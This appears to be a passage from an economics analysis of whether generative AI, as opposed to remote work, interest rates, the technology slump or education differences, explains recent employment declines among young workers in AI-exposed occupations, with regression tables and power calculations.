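Graduates are so concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI that it is hard to separate the effects of exposure from those of education. Suppose a slump in office hiring unrelated to AI raises graduates' unemployment rate by 1 percentage point and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Unemployment would then rise by 0.63 points in the most exposed quartile of occupations, where 63 percent of workers are graduates, and by 0.11 points in the least exposed, where 11 percent are. The half-point gap between the quartiles would look like an effect of AI.

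Dominski, Boes and Lee adjust for each occupation's share of graduates, but this removes the effect of the slump only if it hits all graduates equally. Accountants and teachers both have degrees, but accountants are more exposed to AI. If office hiring slumps while schools keep recruiting, accountants will do worse than teachers, and the difference will appear in the regression as an effect of exposure.

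Comparing graduates with non-graduates removes some of these problems. If an employer stops recruiting for a whole office, hiring falls for both groups and the difference between them may not change. But the two groups mostly hold different jobs, even among exposed occupations. Many exposed non-graduates work in customer service, while many exposed graduates are analysts, engineers or managers. If companies moved their call centres abroad, employment would fall mostly among non-graduates, and it would look as though a degree protects people from AI.

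### Remote work

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24.

Average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, and fell from 1.9 to 1.8 percent among more experienced graduates. The rise came from jobs that people can do remotely, such as software engineering. In jobs such as mechanical engineering, young graduates' relative unemployment rose in 2020 but soon fell back.

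The proposed reason is that new recruits are harder to train from a distance. At one Fortune 500 company, people who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, and younger workers lost the most when they were apart. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After reopening, it resumed hiring them except on teams spread across several locations, an exception that AI would not easily explain.

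The 64 percent is a rough calculation that classifies jobs by whether people could do them at home, not by whether they did. The economist Nick Bloom, quoted in Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI*, also warns against confusing the damage from the Covid lockdowns with the longer-run effect of remote work.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) test remote work and AI against each other, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77 across 683 occupations. The table shows how the junior share of new hires changed after 2022, in percentage points per standard deviation of each kind of exposure.

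| | Each exposure on its own | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |

The AI estimate shrinks because, on its own, it picks up part of the effect of remote work:

AI estimate alone = AI estimate with both + r × remote-work estimate with both

Here r is the rise in remote-work exposure associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in AI exposure. The published estimates imply that r is about 0.65, since −0.41 + 0.65 × (−1.42) is about −1.33. On these figures, remote work accounts for roughly 70 percent of the apparent AI effect.

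Lambert and Schindler also find that employers that offered remote work in their 2021–22 adverts later shifted their hiring and adverts away from juniors by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more than employers with similar exposure to both remote work and AI. The researchers had no equally broad data on which firms adopted AI, so they could not test AI adoption in the same way. They do not rule out strong effects of AI, and their results cover only the mix of junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

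A working paper by Joshua Mask, summarised in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026), finds no consistent negative effects on new workers' pay, hours or employment in AI-exposed occupations.

The CPS allows a direct check because, since October 2022, it has included questions on whether people worked from home and for how many hours. Dominski, Boes and Lee add this information to their main estimate for workers under 30. The estimates are in log points per standard deviation of growth in AI exposure.

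| What the regression holds fixed | Number of workers under 30 |
|---|---|
| No measure of remote work | −8.20 (1.92) |
| Change in the share working remotely, 2023 to 2026 | −7.60 (1.99) |
| Share working remotely at the start | −5.67 (2.69) |
| Both of these | −4.70 (2.79) |
| Share of hours worked remotely, at the start and its change | −4.42 (2.71) |
| Whether people could do the job from home | −8.42 (2.23) |

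Controlling for the change in remote work makes little difference to the estimate, but this is the less demanding check because most of the shift to remote work happened in 2020, before the comparison starts. If employers took a few years to conclude that juniors are hard to train remotely, they would cut junior hiring most where remote work was already common in 2023. Controlling for the 2023 level of remote work removes a third to a half of the estimate. The remaining effect is also imprecise. For example, −4.70 (2.79) is compatible with anything from a fall of 10 log points to a rise of 1.

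On the other hand, these controls may remove part of AI's effect. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split up junior office jobs and put routine tasks into a form that machines can read. An employer might have moved customer queries into an online ticket system in 2020 so that staff could answer them from home, and then used AI to answer the tickets in 2025. AI would then have replaced staff mostly at employers that had gone remote, so a regression would attribute much of the job loss to remote work.

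Neither of the two remote-work studies tests whether remote work explains the decline among young people without degrees, the group with the largest losses in the CPS. Emanuel and colleagues study graduates, and Lambert and Schindler's hiring data come mainly from LinkedIn.

### Weakness before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) finds that the problems in exposed occupations began before people could use generative AI, which is evidence against generative AI having caused them. The study divides monthly unemployment insurance claims by employment to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupation groups from January 2015 to October 2025. This risk is typically 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations. The gap began to narrow sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, and it disappeared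 in some later quarters. After the release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off.

Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from the class of 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT was released.

ChatGPT's release therefore cannot have started all of the deterioration. AI could still have had later effects, because it kept improving and employers took time to adopt it. Frank and colleagues argue that no single date separates the periods before and after AI, which makes the lack of a break in November 2022 less informative.

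Like other claims data, theirs mostly miss reduced hiring, and they end just before the two quarters in which the CPS estimate for young workers is largest. When Dominski, Boes and Lee compare 2025 with 2022, so that most of the starting period comes before ChatGPT, the number of workers under 30 still falls by 4.38 log points (1.85). In the placebo window the estimate is only −0.70 (2.06), so the CPS provides no evidence that this particular decline had begun by 2022.

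### Interest rates

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, which fits the timing of the early weakness better than ChatGPT's release does. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand, and exposed industries may be especially sensitive to this.

In Frank and colleagues' data, the gap in unemployment risk between more and less exposed occupations follows the central bank's policy rate. A regression that leaves out interest rates shows a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release. When the regression allows for exposed occupations responding differently to interest rates, the additional effect after the release is no longer significant.

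This result depends on very little variation in interest rates, because the whole country has one policy rate and the data contain only one large increase. Anything else that changed between early 2022 and 2023, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom, would follow a similar path to interest rates.

Interest rates play a smaller role in other estimates. Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that the Census Bureau paper *You're (not) Hired* attributes up to a quarter of the fall in young workers' employment to monetary policy. They also cite a follow-up note by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that exposed occupations were no more sensitive to interest rates than others. The note measures sensitivity indirectly, so it doesn't settle the question. Dominski, Boes and Lee don't check separately for interest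 rates.

### The technology slump and the pandemic rebound

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and began to cut back in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Other employers of office staff may have overhired too. Dominski, Boes and Lee test these explanations on workers under 30:

| Possible cause | Check | Number of workers under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology slump | Leave out computer and mathematical occupations | −8.45 (2.00) |
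| Industry trends | Adjust for the industries in which each occupation works | −6.57 (2.18) |
| Trends affecting all office work | Compare occupations only within 22 broad groups | −9.72 (3.27) |

Leaving out programmers and similar workers doesn't reduce the estimated decline at all, so a slump in technical jobs cannot explain it. But technology companies also employ recruiters, secretaries and customer service staff, who remain in the data. The industry check, which better captures company-wide cuts, reduces the estimate by about a fifth, so industry trends probably explain some of the decline but not most of it.

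The best evidence that a general slump in office work does not explain the decline comes from comparing occupations within broad groups. Customer service representatives, for example, are compared with other office support staff instead of with nurses or cooks. This removes the effect of any slump that hit all office support staff equally, yet the estimated decline gets slightly larger. A separate problem specific to call centres could still contribute to the estimate.

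The placebo window also helps to test the rebound explanation. If exposed occupations had hired unusually many young people in 2021 and 2022, the placebo estimate should be well above zero. The estimate is −0.70 (2.06), which is compatible with an earlier gain of at most about 3.4 log points. Reversing a gain that large would explain less than half of the later fall of 8.20.

Changes to the exposure measure, the weighting and the occupation codes give estimates between −7.3 and −10.4. These checks make measurement error less likely, but they do not test other causes.

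### What nobody has checked by education

Dominski, Boes and Lee ran the checks for remote work, industry trends and the technology slump on either all workers or workers under 30, but not separately on graduates and non-graduates. For the education groups, they report the placebo window, the fixed-effects regression, and versions with a different exposure measure or different occupation codes. None of these controls for other changes that happened as AI spread.

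The checks therefore support a decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but they don't show that AI caused the difference between education groups. Remote work could be especially important, because Emanuel and colleagues offer it as an explanation for graduates' unemployment. Adding the remote-work measures to the graduate regression would test this.

The table below shows the available results by education. The last column is the non-graduate estimate minus the graduate estimate, with standard errors calculated as if the two estimates were independent.

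| | Non-graduates | Graduates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employment (log points)** | | | |
| Early 2023 to early 2026 | −5.29 (1.67) | 2.83 (1.75) | −8.1 (2.4) |
| Placebo window | −0.61 (1.36) | 2.28 (1.71) | −2.9 (2.2) |
| Fixed-effects regression | −3.53 (1.81) | −0.79 (2.06) | −2.7 (2.7) |
| **Unemployment rate (percentage points)** | | | |
| Early 2023 to early 2026 | −0.01 (0.19) | 0.55 (0.20) | −0.56 (0.28) |
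| Placebo window | 0.11 (0.15) | −0.28 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.19) |
| Fixed-effects regression | −0.25 (0.19) | 0.42 (0.23) | −0.67 (0.30) |

The three-year comparison shows a clear difference in employment, but in exposed occupations, non-graduate employment was probably already falling relative to graduate employment before ChatGPT. Subtracting the earlier difference from the recent one leaves −5.2 (standard error about 3.3), which is not clearly different from zero. The fixed-effects regression doesn't show a clear difference either.

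The difference in unemployment appears in both regressions, so it is less sensitive to the method. It had the opposite sign in the placebo window, when exposed graduates did better than exposed non-graduates. Education gaps of roughly this size can evidently arise without generative AI. The clearest example is graduates aged 50 to 64, whose employment rose in the placebo window by 6.27 log points (2.13) per standard deviation of exposure, about twice the recent estimate of 3.05.

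### Studies that find little or no effect

Some studies find almost no sign of job losses from AI. *AI and Jobs*, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, divides workers into five groups by exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 in the least exposed. Highly exposed workers were also no more likely than before to leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations.

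Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with five exposure measures. Two of the measures showed small relative rises in unemployment among the most exposed workers, of 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Both measures come from language models' ratings of tasks.

These are simple comparisons of groups with very different levels of education, as Eckhardt and Goldschlag acknowledge. Non-graduates' employment usually fluctuates more over the business cycle, so a mild slowdown should hurt the least exposed group most. If the slowdown alone had raised unemployment among the most exposed workers by only 0.1 percentage points, AI could have added another 0.2 and these workers would still appear to be doing better than the least exposed.

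Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, try to deal with such differences. In an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison, unemployment rose by 1.2 percentage points more in occupations with above-median exposure than in the rest. But the two groups were already on different paths before ChatGPT, so the researchers do not attribute the gap to AI.

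The study's preferred method is synthetic difference-in-differences. For each exposed occupation, it finds a weighted mix of less exposed occupations whose unemployment followed a similar path before ChatGPT. If accountants' unemployment rate went from 3 to 4 to 3 percent, the mix might give equal weight to an occupation that went from 2 to 3 to 2 percent and one that went from 4 to 5 to 4 percent. The mix's later unemployment rate is then an estimate of what accountants' rate would have been without AI. With this method, the average effect on unemployment drops to 0.2 percentage points.

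Chen and colleagues also find that weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by $89 in 2010 prices. They conclude that AI has made workers more productive and raised their pay. But in April 2024 the CPS changed how it records very high earnings, and the earnings gap widened particularly in 2024 and 2025. High earners are more common in exposed occupations, so the change could exaggerate the gains there.

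Another reason is that the mix of workers may have changed. Dominski, Boes and Lee find that average hourly earnings rose by 1.94 log points (0.80) per standard deviation of exposure, but changed by −0.09 log points (0.64) for people with the same characteristics. Exposed occupations now employ older and more educated people, who earn more.

Evidence from the Nordic countries is stronger because administrative records there cover almost the whole workforce. Dominski, Boes and Lee cite Kauhanen and Rouvinen's work on Finland, and studies of Norway by Facius and Iacono and by Hernæs and Kostøl, as showing little effect of AI on young workers. If AI were already good enough to replace young office staff everywhere, its effect should be visible in these countries too. But employers there may adopt AI differently or find it harder to dismiss people, so these findings don't rule out employment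 losses in the US.

Frank and colleagues report that chatbot use is nearly universal in Danish workplaces that support it, but a second round of Danish data still shows no measurable effect on earnings. Meng and Chen calculate that the Danish employment results do not rule out a loss of up to about 4.5 percent of early-career jobs at workplaces that encourage chatbot use, assuming older workers' jobs were unaffected. Early-career workers make up about 8 percent of staff at these workplaces, and the results are consistent with a fall of up to 0.33 percentage points in that share.

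### How much job loss a null result can rule out

When a study detects no effect, its data may still be compatible with a large one. Meng and Chen test whether studies that found no effect would have detected one if employers had turned all the time saved by AI into job cuts.

In surveys, American workers report using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. For the dates that Meng and Chen use in their main comparison, an hour of work with AI saves about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes. They assume that

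change in log employment = −q × share of hours worked with AI

where q measures how strongly employment responds. If all the saved time becomes job cuts, q is 0.36. If employers make no cuts, q is zero.

Meng and Chen apply this to a comparison based on the Budget Lab at Yale's regular study of AI and employment. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in exposed occupations grew by 1.3 log points more than in other occupations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.0 to 7.6. Their calculations imply that workers in the exposed group spend about 13 percentage points more of their time using AI. Turning all the saved time into job cuts would therefore reduce their relative employment by

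0.13 × 0.36 = 0.047, or 4.7 log points

The study cannot rule out full conversion, because its q of 0.36 is just below the confidence interval's upper limit of 0.39. In a comparison modelled on Chandar's earlier CPS study, the upper limit is 0.45 and the benchmark is 0.35.

A 10 percent relative loss of jobs in exposed occupations would be well outside the confidence interval, unless something else was boosting employment there. The null results are therefore good evidence against mass displacement up to early 2026, but not against a 4 percent loss.

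The calculation assumes that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure. Across 22 broad occupation groups, Meng and Chen find a relationship only about a quarter as strong, though this may not hold for individual occupations. If the weaker relationship did hold for them, the difference in AI use would be about 3 percentage points, and full conversion would reduce employment by only about 1 log point, which is too small for these studies to detect.

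Displacement could also exceed full conversion if employers cut jobs because they expect AI to improve, or use agents to do work that never shows up as a worker's hours. Meng and Chen chose several details of their method after seeing the results, and the margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is narrow. But an upper limit slightly below 0.36 would still allow nearly as much displacement.

Totals can also hide losses in one group. Workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment, so their clear decline of 8.20 log points alone would reduce the total by about 2 log points. That is close to Dominski, Boes and Lee's estimate for all workers in the same data, −1.89 (1.45), which is not clearly different from zero.

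### Why differences between groups are harder to detect

Whether AI affects non-graduates differently from graduates is a harder question than whether it affects workers at all. Suppose an estimate for all workers has a standard error of s. Splitting the sample into two equal groups gives each group half the data, which raises its standard error to about 1.4s. The difference between the groups contains the sampling error of both:

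standard error of the difference = √(2s² + 2s²) = 2s

Detecting a difference between two groups takes about four times as much data as detecting an overall effect of the same size with the same reliability. If the difference is half as large as the overall effect, it takes about sixteen times as much.

In Dominski, Boes and Lee's results for young workers, the standard error rises from 1.92 for everyone under 30 to about 4.3 for the difference between non-graduates and graduates. The estimated difference is about 7 log points, but it would have to be nearly 9 to be clearly different from zero. If the true difference were 7, a survey like this would detect it only about one time in three.

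Raising that chance to 80 percent would take roughly three times as much data, equivalent to a CPS of 180,000 households. Even that may not be enough, because occupations grow and shrink for many reasons besides AI, and interviewing more people would not reduce that variation. To the extent that those other causes affect graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation equally, the comparison would be somewhat more precise than these figures suggest.
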